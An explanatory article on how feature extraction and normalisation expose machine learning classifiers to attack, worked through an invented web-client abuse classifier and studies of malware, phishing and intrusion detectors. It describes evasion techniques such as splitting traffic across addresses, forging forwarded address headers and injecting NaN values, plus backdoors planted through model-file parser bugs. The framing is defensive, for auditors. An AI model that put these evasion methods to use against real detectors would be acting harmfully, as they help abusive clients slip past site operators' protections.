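# Feature extraction and normalisation as an attack surface in machine learning pipelines

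## How a raw input becomes a classifier's decision

A machine learning classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, using a rule that a training algorithm derived from examples. The rule works on numbers, so other software first opens the image, sound recording or web request, measures some of its properties and usually rescales the measurements. This preparatory software is part of the system's attack surface, which is all the points at which an outsider can influence the system, because anyone who can make the software produce a wrong number can change the decision even when the classifier works as designed.

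Researchers have mostly studied parts of the system other than feature extraction and normalisation. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) surveys the security literature and lists attacks for every phase of development, from data collection to retraining. Most of the research it reviews deals with corrupted training data, attacks on the learning algorithm, inputs that deceive a finished model, and model theft.

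### From bytes to a decision

The pipeline is the series of steps from raw input to decision. The raw input is the file, text, sound or request as it arrives from outside. A decoder, or parser, turns its bytes into structured data, such as pixels, sound samples, characters or fields. Further code measures this data to produce features, each a number that describes the input. Together, an input's features form its feature vector. Normalisation rescales the features to a common range or spread. The classifier then computes a score from the rescaled vector and derives the decision from that score.

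Mathematically the pipeline is a composition of functions:

decision = c(n(m(d(x))))

where x is the raw input, d the decoder, m the measuring code, n the normalisation and c the classifier. Feature extraction is the name for d and m together, along with any resizing of images or resampling of sound that happens on the way. Each function receives only the output of the function inside it. Whatever d or m drops or garbles is lost to every later step, and if two different raw inputs lead to the same feature vector, the classifier has to treat them alike.

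Suppose a website operator wants to block abusive clients, where a client is any program that sends the site requests, such as a browser or an automated script. The parser splits each request into fields such as the sender's address and the message length. The measuring code groups requests by sender over one minute and computes two features: requests per minute, r, and average bytes per request, b. A client that sent 50 requests totalling 35,000 bytes in that minute has r = 50 and b = 700. The feature vector omits which pages the client requested, in what order and with what content, so these details can't affect the classifier's decision.

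Authors draw the boundaries between the steps in different places. Xiong and colleagues treat preprocessing as a separate phase before feature extraction. In *Summoning Demons*, a study of exploitable bugs in machine learning software, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) put normalisation after extraction and call it common but optional. They also regard extraction as the system's only connection to the outside world, though that depends on what counts as an input. For an audit, the order of the steps matters more than their names, because a check placed after a step can only examine that step's output.

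### Training and use

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a classifier's training stage from its deployment stage. In training, the algorithm receives examples with known labels, for instance clients that an administrator has marked as abusive or harmless. As Stevens and colleagues describe it, the current version of the model makes a prediction for each example, a cost function measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and a minimisation algorithm adjusts the model to reduce that distance. This repeats until the model fits well enough. In deployment, new inputs without labels go through the same extraction and normalisation, and the finished model predicts their labels. Some operators later retrain the model on new data.

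Normalisation has its own training stage. To rescale a feature, the software needs to know which values are usual for it, so it computes a mean, spread, minimum or maximum from the training examples and stores the result. In use, the software applies these fitted statistics unchanged to each new input, though some designs recompute them from incoming data. Keeping them fixed matters because the classifier's weights, the factors by which it multiplies the features, are meaningful only in the units that the fitted statistics define. If the units change and the weights don't, the score for the same input changes.

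A model can become much less accurate if its inputs are normalised in training but not in use. The *Common pitfalls* page in the guide to scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, shows this with a model that predicts a number from one synthetic feature. The mean squared error on the test data was 0.90 when the code applied the same normalisation to the training and test data, and 62.80 when it normalised only the training data. The faulty code still ran to the end and returned predictions as usual. A difference between how features are computed in training and in use is called a training-serving mismatch. The guide recommends chaining the scaler and the model into one object so that nobody can call the model without the scaler. This prevents someone from forgetting the normalisation step, but it doesn't help if the scaler's stored statistics are wrong.

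The scikit-learn guide also warns against fitting preparatory steps on the test set, the labelled examples that developers hold back to evaluate a model, because this inflates the test score. Its example uses 200 samples with 10,000 random features and two randomly assigned labels, so no method should exceed about 50% accuracy. When the code selected the 25 most promising features from all the data before splitting off the test set, accuracy was 76%. Selecting them from the training data alone reduced accuracy to 50%. This example covers only feature selection, but the guide applies the warning to almost every transformation in the library, including the standard scaler. An auditor who sees a good test score should therefore check which data the normalisation was fitted on.

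Researchers on network traffic follow the same discipline. *BGA* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious encrypted traffic, describes a "Split-then-Fit" protocol, which uses only the training data to set statistical parameters and choose features. The features resemble those of the website above: the distribution of packet sizes, the variance of the gaps between packets, and the total duration of a connection. Before training, the protocol deletes records with missing values or infinite durations, and removes timestamps so that the model cannot learn that attacks happen at particular hours on particular weekdays. It also converts each network protocol into a row of zeros and ones, which keeps all protocols equally far apart. Live traffic has to be prepared in the same way. Deleting an incomplete record is harmless in a training set, but in live traffic that record belongs to a client waiting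 for an answer.

### Three formulas for normalisation

Min-max scaling brings a feature into a fixed range, usually 0 to 1:

x' = (x − min) / (max − min)

Here min and max are the smallest and largest values in the training data, so later values can fall outside the scaled range. In the example for scikit-learn's *MinMaxScaler*, the training values of a feature run from −1 to 1, and a later value of 2 is scaled to 1.5. The scaler can clip such values to the limit of the range, but it does not do so by default.

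Standardisation gives every feature a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training data, so that no feature dominates merely because its numbers are large:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely values scatter around the mean, and z is the number of standard deviations a value lies above or below it. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *StandardScaler*, a feature whose variance is orders of magnitude larger than that of the others can dominate and keep a model from learning from them. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so if bytes per request have a standard deviation of 200 and requests per minute have one of 10, their variances are 40,000 and 100.

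Scaling by median and interquartile range serves the same purpose for data with a few extreme values:

x' = (x − median) / (Q3 − Q1)

The median is the middle value of the training data, and Q1 and Q3 are the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the data lie, so the divisor, the interquartile range, is the width of the middle half of the data. scikit-learn's *RobustScaler* uses this formula because outliers can distort the mean and the variance. For example, if the largest of the values 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 becomes 3,000, the median stays at 20 and the interquartile range at 10, but the mean rises from 20 to 614.

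For each feature, all three formulas subtract one stored number and divide by another. These numbers are fitted statistics or values derived directly from them, and everything the classifier computes depends on both.

### A classifier of web clients

The website's classifier can now get numbers. They are invented and chosen for easy arithmetic; a real system would have many more features. In the training data, requests per minute have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, and bytes per request have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 200. The pipeline standardises both:

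z_r = (r − 20) / 10

z_b = (b − 500) / 200

The classifier is a logistic regression, which Vassilev and colleagues define as a linear classifier that predicts the probability that an observation belongs to a class. It computes a weighted sum of the features, the score s, and converts the score into a probability of abuse, p:

s = 2·z_r + z_b − 2

p = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

where e is about 2.718. The second formula turns any score into a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives exactly 0.5, and large positive scores approach 1. The website blocks a client when p exceeds 0.5, which is the same as blocking when s is greater than 0.

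For the client with r = 50 and b = 700, z_r is 3 and z_b is 1. The score is 2·3 + 1 − 2 = 5, which gives a probability of 0.993, so the website blocks the client. A client with average values on both features has z_r = 0 and z_b = 0, so its score is −2 and its probability is 0.119.

| Client | r | b | z_r | z_b | s | p | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 20 | 500 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.119 | admit |
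| On the boundary | 30 | 500 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | admit |
| Busy | 50 | 700 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.993 | block |

Substituting the two normalisation formulas into the score gives it in raw units:

s = 0.2·r + 0.005·b − 8.5

The score rises by 0.2 for each additional request per minute, and also by 0.2 for every 40 additional bytes per request. A client that sends requests of average size crosses the boundary above 30 requests per minute, and one that sends 700 bytes per request crosses it above 25.

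The score depends on seven stored numbers. Three of them, the weights 2 and 1 and the constant −2, are what most people would call the model. The other four are the scaler's fitted statistics, 20, 10, 500 and 200, and the formula in raw units shows that they affect the score just as much. If the model file is protected but the scaler's settings can be edited, an attacker can still change the score by altering those four numbers.

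### What can go wrong

Evasion means making a trained classifier misjudge an input. For the website, the obvious case is an abusive client whose score stays at 0 or below. The seven stored numbers are intact, but r or b is misleading. Poisoning means corrupting the data used to fit the classifier or its normalisation, which for the website damages the stored numbers themselves. It takes effect later, on inputs that may have nothing to do with the attacker.

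Denial of service means that legitimate users no longer get what the system should provide. Stevens and colleagues mean denial of service caused by software faults, such as an application that crashes or stops reading data too early. In the survey by Xiong and colleagues, a system that is running normally can also become unavailable because it produces too many false positives, which are harmless inputs flagged as harmful. An intrusion detector that raises too many false alarms ends up ignored or disrupts the traffic it should protect. The web classifier could stop making decisions because its parser crashed, or it could lock out customers because it scored everyone too high.

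If a fault in the pipeline's software lets an attacker run their own code on the machine, they can alter features, fitted statistics, weights and decisions. Stevens and colleagues therefore rank code execution as the most powerful outcome, but they add that an attacker may prefer a weaker one that is harder to notice.

Code execution through a faulty parser does not fit well into the standard NIST terminology, which mainly covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves those that resemble conventional cyberattacks to other taxonomies. The terminology does include control over source code, including third-party libraries, among an attacker's possible capabilities. But an auditor who checked only its attack classes, such as evasion and poisoning, could easily miss a memory error in an image decoder.

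In a silent failure, a fault produces a wrong output without an error message. This can accompany evasion or poisoning. A crash at least alerts the operator that something is broken. Stevens and colleagues point out that people often use machine learning systems as black boxes, and that an exploit which only skews predictions typically has no other side effect that would reveal it. The web classifier, for example, would still log a plausible probability for every client.

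## Listing every way outside data can reach the classifier

An audit needs a complete list of the routes by which outside data can reach the classifier. Stevens and colleagues list only feature extraction, which they call "the sole communication port" between a machine learning system and its environment. They conclude that every attack from outside has to exploit a weakness there. Deriving this claim shows that it holds only under certain conditions. If it held without exception, an auditor could concentrate on the feature extraction code.

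### Why a raw input has only one way in

Let f stand for the whole of feature extraction, so that f(x) = m(d(x)) and

decision = c(n(f(x)))

Suppose an attacker controls only the raw input x and replaces it with x'. If f(x') = f(x), n and c produce the same decision, so the attacker can change the decision only by changing the output of f.

The argument assumes that no later step reads x by another path. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) state this condition in *Certified Interface Aliases* for vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. What the model receives must depend on the original image only through the output of a processing stage. A side branch that passes the model a high-resolution copy of the image breaks the condition. The website would break it by admitting every client whose browser name looks like a search engine's, because an attacker could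 then change the decision by using such a name, without changing r or b.

The argument also assumes that n and c stay fixed while x varies. In a real program they are code and numbers in memory, possibly near the data the parser is handling. Stevens and colleagues point out that an attack on one component can damage others by corrupting data structures in memory, as well as by passing on a wrong output. If a parser bug lets x overwrite a weight, the attack still enters through f, but the formula no longer describes what the system does.

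### Every attacker can reach extraction

Some attackers know the weights or can edit the training data, but anyone can send a request, and extraction processes it before the classifier judges it. In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) list five kinds of power an attacker may have: access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the trained model, feedback about its decisions, and depth of manipulation (whether the attacker changes real traffic or the feature values themselves). The attacker they consider most realistic changes real traffic and can guess some of the features, but has neither feedback nor access to the training data.

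An attacker would need control over the code that converts traffic into features to change feature values directly. Apruzzese and colleagues rank this among the least realistic attacks because they think an attacker who had already taken over the detector would have more direct ways to reach any goal. Their ranking assumes that parsers are secure, but some of the memory errors that Stevens and colleagues found in image and archive readers could give an outsider this kind of control through a single malicious file.

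Attackers who can change only the raw input can still do measurable damage. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) studies detectors of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to collect passwords. It distinguishes four places where a manipulation can enter: the website itself, the preprocessing, the model and the output. An ordinary phisher can change only the website. In tests of 18 detectors against 12 attacks each, the realistic attacks, which require very few resources, degraded detection by 3 to 10%, much less than the near-total failures in many papers on adversarial attacks. Some detectors withstood the most realistic attacks entirely.

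### Why attackers cannot choose features freely

Extraction also restricts attackers, because they have to find a real input that yields the features they want. Suppose the owner of the busy client with r = 50 and b = 700 needs all 50 requests a minute. To bring the score, 0.2·r + 0.005·b − 8.5, down to 0, the owner would have to lower b to −300, but a request can't have a negative length. Even if requests could be empty, the website would block any client that sent more than 42 a minute.

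Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give this restriction a general form. The feature space contains the vectors, and the problem space contains the real objects, such as programs, documents or web requests. An attack in the problem space has to satisfy four kinds of constraint:

- The attacker must have the means to make the change.
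- The object must still do what the attacker needs it to do.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It must survive automatic clean-up that involves no machine learning.

As an example of the last constraint, they mention an earlier attack that added entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that declares the app's permissions and components. A filter that detects unused permissions can remove such entries.

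Attackers also have to accept unwanted changes. Because the measuring code groups requests by sender, the owner of the busy client could split the 50 requests between two addresses. Each address then has r = 25 and b = 700, which gives a score of 0, and the website admits both. If the site also makes each address log in first, with an extra 700-byte request, r rises to 26 and the score to 0.2, so the website blocks both. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features, which can help or hurt the attacker. The owner can get back in by using a third address, which brings every score down to −1.4 or less.

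Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that real objects impose on the features. The reverse holds if the attacker knows how to produce any permitted change in the features, as when someone can set every pixel of an image independently. An auditor can use the necessary condition to end a search early. With r fixed at 50 and b at least 0, no vector evades the web classifier, so no request does either. *Phantomware* (2026) makes the same point about malicious software, where the set of working variants that evade a detector can be empty, and then no algorithm will find one. But whether the set is empty depends on what the defender assumes about the attacker. In the website example, it was no longer empty once the owner had a second address.

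Tests that skip the problem space tend to exaggerate the danger. *Tarallo* (2025) observes that some feature vectors correspond to no valid executable program, and *REPLICANT* (2026) notes that extraction often discards information, so an attacker cannot work back from a vector to a program. According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), the constraints described by Pierazzi and colleagues explain why success rates measured on feature vectors are systematically higher than attackers could achieve in practice. This affects much of the older evidence, since most of the attacks on intrusion detectors up to 2019 that Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed changed feature values directly. They ask anyone who simulates such attacks to rule out impossible values, such as a network packet above 64 kilobytes, and to preserve the dependencies between features.

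The constraints make the attack harder, sometimes only slightly. Using a dataset of 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted working code from harmless apps into malicious ones. The altered apps evaded both DREBIN, a well-known malware classifier, and a hardened version of it, and each took a few minutes on average to produce. These results assume an attacker who knows the classifier completely.

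Defenders can also exploit the constraints. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) use features that an attacker can only increase and a classifier whose score never falls when a feature rises, so nothing the attacker adds can lower the score. They advise against histograms, because an attacker who cannot remove a string from a program can still lower the share of a given byte by adding other strings.

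Bytes per request has the same weakness, since it is an average. A client that sends 10 requests of 1,500 bytes has a score of 1, and the website blocks it. If the client adds 10 requests of 100 bytes, r rises to 20, b falls to 800, and the score drops to −0.5, so the website lets it in even though it has sent more traffic. Total bytes per minute would be a safer feature, because extra requests can only raise it. However, the guarantee covers only the changes the defender has listed, and spreading traffic over several addresses lowers each address's total bytes and request count. Gimenez and colleagues also report a trade-off between this kind of robustness and detection performance.

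### Inputs that no classifier can tell apart

In the terms of Pierazzi and colleagues, feature extraction is usually not surjective, meaning that some feature vectors correspond to no raw input, which restricts attackers. It is usually not injective either, so different raw inputs can produce the same vector, which helps attackers.

Suppose a shopper opens 20 product pages in a minute while a script tries 20 passwords, and each sends 10,000 bytes in total. Both have r = 20 and b = 500. Because of this collision, both get the average client's probability of 0.119, and the website admits both. A different classifier could block both, but no classifier that reads only r and b could separate them. Making random choices wouldn't help, because both clients would have the same chance of being admitted.

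Cakiroglu and colleagues calculate how much collisions limit accuracy. When two inputs with opposite correct answers collide, a classifier's average accuracy on the pair is exactly one half, however it analyses their shared vector. If a fraction κ of all pairs with opposite answers collide, accuracy over all those pairs cannot exceed 1 − κ/2, which is 95% when a tenth of them collide. This limit requires exact collisions, because some classifier could exploit even a tiny difference. Cakiroglu and colleagues construct such collisions for the resizing step of several image processors.

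This follows from the data-processing inequality. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) discusses a version in which garbling data cannot lower the best achievable risk, meaning the expected loss from errors under the best possible decision rule. No later step can use f's output to restore what f discarded. Retraining the web classifier on the same two features will never expose the password script, but adding a count of failed logins might.

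Extraction does not have to keep everything. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) note that the inequality rules out any benefit from preprocessing for an optimal classifier, but real classifiers learn from limited data. They prove that, in the two-class setting they analyse, some preprocessing improves accuracy for any finite number of training examples. An auditor therefore has to ask whether the discarded details distinguish abusive clients from harmless ones, as the order and targets of requests probably do.

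### Routes that do not pass through extraction

The derivation began with an attacker who controls only x. The decision depends on other things as well, which a fuller formula makes visible:

decision = c(n(f(x; k); t, B); w)

Here k stands for the settings of the extraction code, including the list of features; t for the fitted statistics; B for other inputs that the software processes at the same time; and w for the classifier's weights and constant.

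Labels influence w without passing through f. In the architecture Stevens and colleagues describe, labels enter at the cost function, and Apruzzese and colleagues mention flipped labels as one form of poisoning. If the website's administrators label clients as abusive after complaints, a competitor can corrupt the labels with false complaints without sending the site a request. Periodic retraining on live traffic gives attackers a less direct route through f. Apruzzese and colleagues consider this route unreliable because attackers who cannot see the training data do not know whether it includes their samples.

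Model files are another route, because a trained model is stored in a file that a program has to parse. *Incubated Machine Learning Exploits* (Hussain, 2024), a talk at the security conference DEF CON 32, described how attackers can exploit parsing bugs to plant a backdoor, which makes a model give a chosen output whenever the input contains a chosen trigger. The outline of the same talk published by BSides Las Vegas (2024) includes a parser disagreement in the library for safetensors, a file format for model weights. In principle, this could let a security scanner approve one model while the server runs another. The backdoor is already in place when the trigger arrives in an ordinary x. Hussain's examples include audit findings and proofs of concept, which show that the route exists but do not measure how often attackers use it.

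Settings can go wrong without an attacker. Cloudflare (2025) traced a large outage to its bot detection feature file, which doubled in size after a change to database permissions.

When the software recomputes its normalisation from each incoming batch, one user's values shift everybody's scaled features. The website has a similar problem even with fixed statistics, because it counts an office whose staff share one internet address as a single client. One employee's script can therefore lock out all the others.

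The claim that feature extraction, f, is the single port for external input is true or false depending on what "external input" means. If it means the samples that a system classifies or learns from, the claim holds, provided that no side path exists. This is close to the threat model of Stevens and colleagues, in which the adversary controls some of the program's inputs and cannot stop other users from submitting theirs, which also enter through f. If the term covers everything that originates outside the organisation, the claim is false, because labels and third-party model files can enter by other routes. Counting every file loader and labelling tool as feature extraction would make the claim true by definition, but it would then no longer help an auditor decide where to look. An audit limited to external inputs would also miss feature lists that the organisation generates itself, since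 neither definition includes them.

### The inventory

Building the list backwards, from the numbers that determine the decision to their sources, is safer because someone who starts from the known inputs will find only the routes they already had in mind. The website's score depends on r, b and the seven stored numbers. For each feature, the auditor records who can write its source, which code reads it, which fitted statistics it uses and which check applies to it. The stored numbers, and the labels and settings used to produce them, have separate rows.

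"Who can write" needs to specify the type of access. Xiong and colleagues grade an attacker's access to data, from weak to strong, as reading, injecting, modifying and corrupting. A client can inject requests into the traffic but cannot modify other people's requests, whereas someone with access to the training database may be able to both inject and modify data. The table should also include indirect writers, such as people whose complaints become labels.

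For the website, with invented entries, the inventory might look like this:

| Item | Who can write its source | Code that reads it | Fitted statistics it uses | Check it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r, requests per minute | Any client; anyone sharing its address | Request parser, counter per address | Mean 20, standard deviation 10 | None |
| b, bytes per request | Any client; anyone sharing its address | Request parser, byte counter, division by r | Mean 500, standard deviation 200 | Upper limit on request size |
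| Labels | Administrators; anyone whose complaints they accept | Training script | None | None |
| Fitted statistics | Staff who deploy the scaler; clients in the training data | Fitting script, scaler file loader | All four | None |
| Weights and constant | Staff who deploy the model; its supplier, if it has one; anyone who influences the training data or labels | Training script, model file loader | All four, during training | Checksum when the file loads |
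| Feature list and time window | Staff; scripts that generate settings | Settings loader | Decides which pair applies to which feature | None |

A check in the last column may cover less than it appears to. The limit on request size stops very long requests, but the client that lowered its average did so with short ones. The checksum detects only changes made to the model file after the sum was computed, so it misses any backdoor already in the file. The tests that Apruzzese and colleagues recommend for simulated attacks would also work here as live checks: b should never fall below the length of the shortest possible request, and r times b should match the server's separate byte count.

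The column on writers often takes the most work, because a feature can depend on a field that people don't think of as an input. To compute r, the counter needs the sender's address. If the website sits behind a proxy, a server that forwards requests on behalf of clients, the parser may take this address from a line in the request header. A client can write that line unless the proxy overwrites it. If the busy client invented a new address for each request, it would appear as 50 clients, each with r = 1, b = 700 and a score of −4.8, and all 50 requests would get through. It could also write a competitor's address and have the website block the competitor. To prevent this, the proxy should replace whatever the client wrote with the address of the actual connection.

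## Working out what a wrong feature value does to the decision

The inventory records who can influence each feature. To prioritise its entries, an auditor also needs to know how much a wrong value changes the decision. That depends on the size and direction of the error and on the type of classifier.

### Errors in a linear score

If extraction delivers x + d instead of x, the web classifier's score changes by

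Δs = w·d / σ

where w is the feature's weight and σ its standard deviation in the training data. For requests per minute this comes to 0.2·d, and for bytes per request to 0.005·d. The busy client with r = 50 and b = 700 has a score of 5, so the website admits it if r comes out too low by 25 or more.

An error in b alone would have to lower it to −300 to change the decision, which no client can do but faulty code can. Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-based anomaly detection across datasets of varied integrity*, counted 299,597 negative entries in one day of CICIDS2017, a widely used collection of recorded network traffic, including in durations and bytes per second. Limits that hold for real inputs therefore don't protect a classifier from errors in its own extraction code.

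A mix-up of units produces a large error at once. If someone rewrites the request counter so that it reports requests per second, the busy client's 50 requests per minute arrive as 0.833:

z_r = (0.833 − 20) / 10 = −1.917

s = 2·(−1.917) + 1 − 2 = −4.83

The probability of abuse falls from 0.993 to 0.008, and the website admits the client. At 700 bytes per request, a client would now have to send more than 1,500 requests a minute, instead of 25, before the website blocked it. Nothing alerts the operator to this failure. The opposite mistake, counting per hour, would turn one request per minute into 60 and block every client, whatever the size of its requests. The operator would probably hear about that mistake sooner, because locked-out customers complain.

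The damage comes from the mismatch between the wrong feature value and the fitted statistics. If the same counter had supplied the training data, the mean would have been 0.333 and the standard deviation 0.167, and z_r would have been 3, as before. An error that is the same in training and use can therefore cancel out completely.

### The same errors in other classifiers

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold and chooses a branch based on the result. A tree for the website might block a client if r exceeds 30, block it if b exceeds 1,200, and admit it otherwise. If the busy client's r is lowered from 50 to 31, the client is still blocked, but if r is lowered to 30, the client is admitted. An error can change the decision only if it moves a feature's value across a threshold, and once the value has passed the last threshold, a larger error has no further effect.

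A nearest-neighbour classifier stores training examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one. The distance between two clients is the square root of the summed squared differences of their scaled features, so one very large difference can outweigh all the others. Suppose the classifier has stored a harmless client with r = 20 and b = 900 and an abusive one with r = 50 and b = 700. The busy client matches the abusive example exactly. If the byte counter starts reporting bits, b becomes 5,600 and z_b becomes 25.5. The client is now 24.5 from the abusive example and 23.7 from the harmless one, so the classifier admits it even though its request rate still matches the abusive example's.

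| Values delivered for the busy client | Linear model | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 50, b = 700 (correct) | block | block | block |
| r = 0.833, b = 700 (requests per second) | admit | admit | admit |
| r = 50, b = 5,600 (bits) | block | block | admit |

The second fault also harms the linear model. It raises the average client's score from −2 to 15.5, so the website blocks ordinary visitors.

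In a neural network, each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function. Many networks use max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into 0. If a unit computes max(0, z_r − 1) and passes the result on with a weight of 4, an error in z_r has no effect while z_r stays below 1, but above 1 the error is multiplied by 4. The effects of successive layers multiply. If each of five layers can enlarge an error by at most a factor of 3, the error can grow by at most a factor of 243, and if each layer at least halves it, at most 1/32 remains. These are upper limits, and the actual effect varies from input to input, so an auditor has to measure it by running the network on altered values.

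Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, measured this on four detectors of network attacks, two built from many decision trees and two neural networks. He changed only features that he judged an attacker could control, and at most roughly doubled a typical feature. For the tree models, one search tried values just below and just above every threshold within reach, up to 24 per feature. A tree's output is constant between thresholds, so this search finds the worst error in a single feature exactly, provided there are no more thresholds than trials. Under the most damaging method of alteration tried, the tree models still detected about 99.7% of the altered attacks, and the weaker neural network detected 90.9%. When the test traffic came from later in each recording, that network dropped to 80.3%, while the tree models stayed above 98%.

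These figures apply to moderate errors, and a classifier that tolerates them can still fail on values unlike any in its training data. The unit error above divides a feature by 60, which is well outside the budget. Zaro also found that the same detectors did much worse on types of attack missing from their training data, with average detection rates of 76.2% for the best and 22.8% for the worst.

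### NaN and infinity

Computers have special values for results that are not ordinary numbers. Dividing a non-zero number by zero gives infinity, while 0/0 and infinity minus infinity give NaN. Any sum or product that includes a NaN is NaN, and every comparison of size with a NaN is false.

If the website's byte counter adds up the message lengths that clients declare, a client can declare a length of "nan", which Python's `float()` function accepts. This turns b, z_b, s and p into NaN. The test "p > 0.5" is then false, so the busy client gets in at any request rate. If the rule were instead to admit when p is at most 0.5 and otherwise block, the same client would be blocked. The two rules are equivalent for ordinary numbers, so tests that use only ordinary numbers will not distinguish them.

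Infinite values have a more predictable effect. An infinite r gives a probability of 1 and a block, while a b of minus infinity gives a probability of 0. If both occur, the sum is NaN.

In a hand-written decision tree, a NaN fails every "greater than" test and follows the "no" branch. In a nearest-neighbour search, every distance becomes NaN, so a loop that updates its best candidate only when it finds a smaller distance never updates it. In a unit that computes max(0, x), the result can depend on argument order, because Python's built-in function returns 0 for max(0, NaN) but NaN for max(NaN, 0). If it returns 0, the NaN disappears and the network calculates an ordinary-looking score.

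Common libraries handle NaN and infinity differently. scikit-learn's *StandardScaler* ignores NaN when it computes its statistics and leaves it unchanged when it scales new data, but it rejects infinity. scikit-learn's logistic regression rejects both with an error. Its decision trees have accepted NaN as a missing value since version 1.3, and if a feature had no missing values in training, they send a NaN down whichever branch received more training examples. XGBoost, a library for combining trees, also treats NaN as missing and learns which branch missing values should take at each split. Because these rules change between versions, the reliable check is to send a NaN through the deployed system and look at the decision. If the library raises an error, the result depends on the surrounding code, which may well admit a client whenever scoring fails.

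NaN can also damage training. Stevens and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that programs which compute logarithms and square roots are particularly prone to producing NaN, and that a cost function which keeps returning NaN can leave the minimisation algorithm running forever without improving the model. In plain gradient descent, a single NaN in the update turns a weight into NaN, and every prediction that uses the weight is then NaN too.

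Developers often delete incomplete records or fill in the missing values, and both can bias the result. The traffic features in CICIDS2017 come from CICFlowMeter, a program that groups packets into flows, each covering one network connection, and measures each one. A one-packet flow has no intervals between packets, so the statistics on those intervals are undefined. In *Fixes for labelling scripts*, a correction proposed on GitHub, mlanvin (2023) reported that a script deleted flows with undefined values (NaN) before labelling them. As a result, almost half the flows from port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for open services, lost their attack label. Port scans consist largely of such short flows, so deleting incomplete records from a training set is harmless only if those records are equally common in attack and normal traffic.

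The participants disagreed about what to put in the gaps. mlanvin preferred −1, a value outside the normal range, because 0 bytes per second would wrongly suggest that no data had been exchanged. Others preferred 0, since negative inputs might cause trouble in neural networks.

For the website's linear model, the choice between 0 and −1 for a missing length makes almost no difference. A client with r = 40 and b = 700 has a score of 3, which is over the limit. If it leaves out its length and the software fills in either value, the score drops to about −0.5 and the website lets it in. Filling in the training mean of 500 would give a score of 2 and keep it out. A decision tree can separate −1 from 0 with a threshold and learn that missing lengths are suspicious. A linear model can learn this only if the developers add a separate feature that records whether the length was missing.

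### An accident at Cloudflare

The final score can also need a fallback value. On 18 November 2025, many websites that use Cloudflare to relay and filter their traffic began to show error pages. Cloudflare found that no attack had caused the errors. Its bot detection model reads a file that lists the features to use, which a database query regenerated every few minutes. The query specified a table but not its database. After engineers changed the access permissions at 11:05 UTC, the query also returned columns from a second database, so the file contained many features twice. The software had reserved memory for at most 200 features, far more than the roughly 60 in use, and the faulty file exceeded that limit.

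Cloudflare was running two versions of its proxy. The new one had no code to handle the error, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The old one kept working but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers whose rules blocked suspected bots turned away large numbers of legitimate visitors, while customers who didn't use the score noticed nothing. The website in the running example uses the opposite scale, so a default probability of zero would have admitted everyone. Before choosing a fallback value, developers have to check which decision it leads to.

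The new permissions had reached only part of the database cluster, so good and bad files alternated at first, and the service recovered and failed again. This made engineers suspect an attack, as did an unrelated failure of Cloudflare's status page. They stopped distributing new files and restored an old one, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Cloudflare has since said it will check the configuration files it generates in the same way as files supplied by users.

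The size limit at least made the fault visible. If the website's feature list were duplicated to r, r, b, b and the software used the first two entries, the request count would replace bytes per request. The score of a client that sends 10 requests of 1,500 bytes would fall from 1 to −6.45, and the website would admit the client without any program crashing.

### What the errors in CICIDS2017 did to results

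Extraction errors persisted for years in CICIDS2017, a dataset that researchers rely on. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, read the source code of CICFlowMeter, the tool that extracted the dataset's features, and found that it ended flows too early. A TCP connection closes only after each side has sent a packet marked FIN to show that it has finished, but CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN. The remaining packets, usually just two, became a separate flow with the same label as the original. These meaningless flows made up 25.9% of the dataset.

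The labels were a separate problem because the dataset's creators had assigned them by address and time, so a connection from an attacking machine counted as an attack even if it failed before transmitting anything. Engelen and colleagues repaired the flows, then relabelled these empty connections, which they treated as harmless in their tests. After each step they trained and tested a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The table gives its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks found. A perfect score is 1.

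| Class | Original data | Flows repaired | Flows repaired and relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Password guessing on websites | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Port scan | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| All classes, weighted by size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Repairing the extraction did little to improve these scores and lowered two of them. According to Engelen and colleagues, the classifier had memorised the leftovers, whose header lengths and packet counts reflected the attack tools rather than malicious activity. For some attacks, the leftovers were easier to recognise than the real flows. The large gains came with the relabelling, and some of them were probably due to an easier task, since about two thirds of the botnet flows no longer counted as attacks. Engelen and colleagues defend the relabelling by arguing that a detector that classifies each flow in isolation cannot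 determine the purpose of a failed connection.

The overall score stayed at 0.99 throughout. Harmless traffic dominates the dataset, so a classifier can miss half the botnet flows without visibly changing the average.

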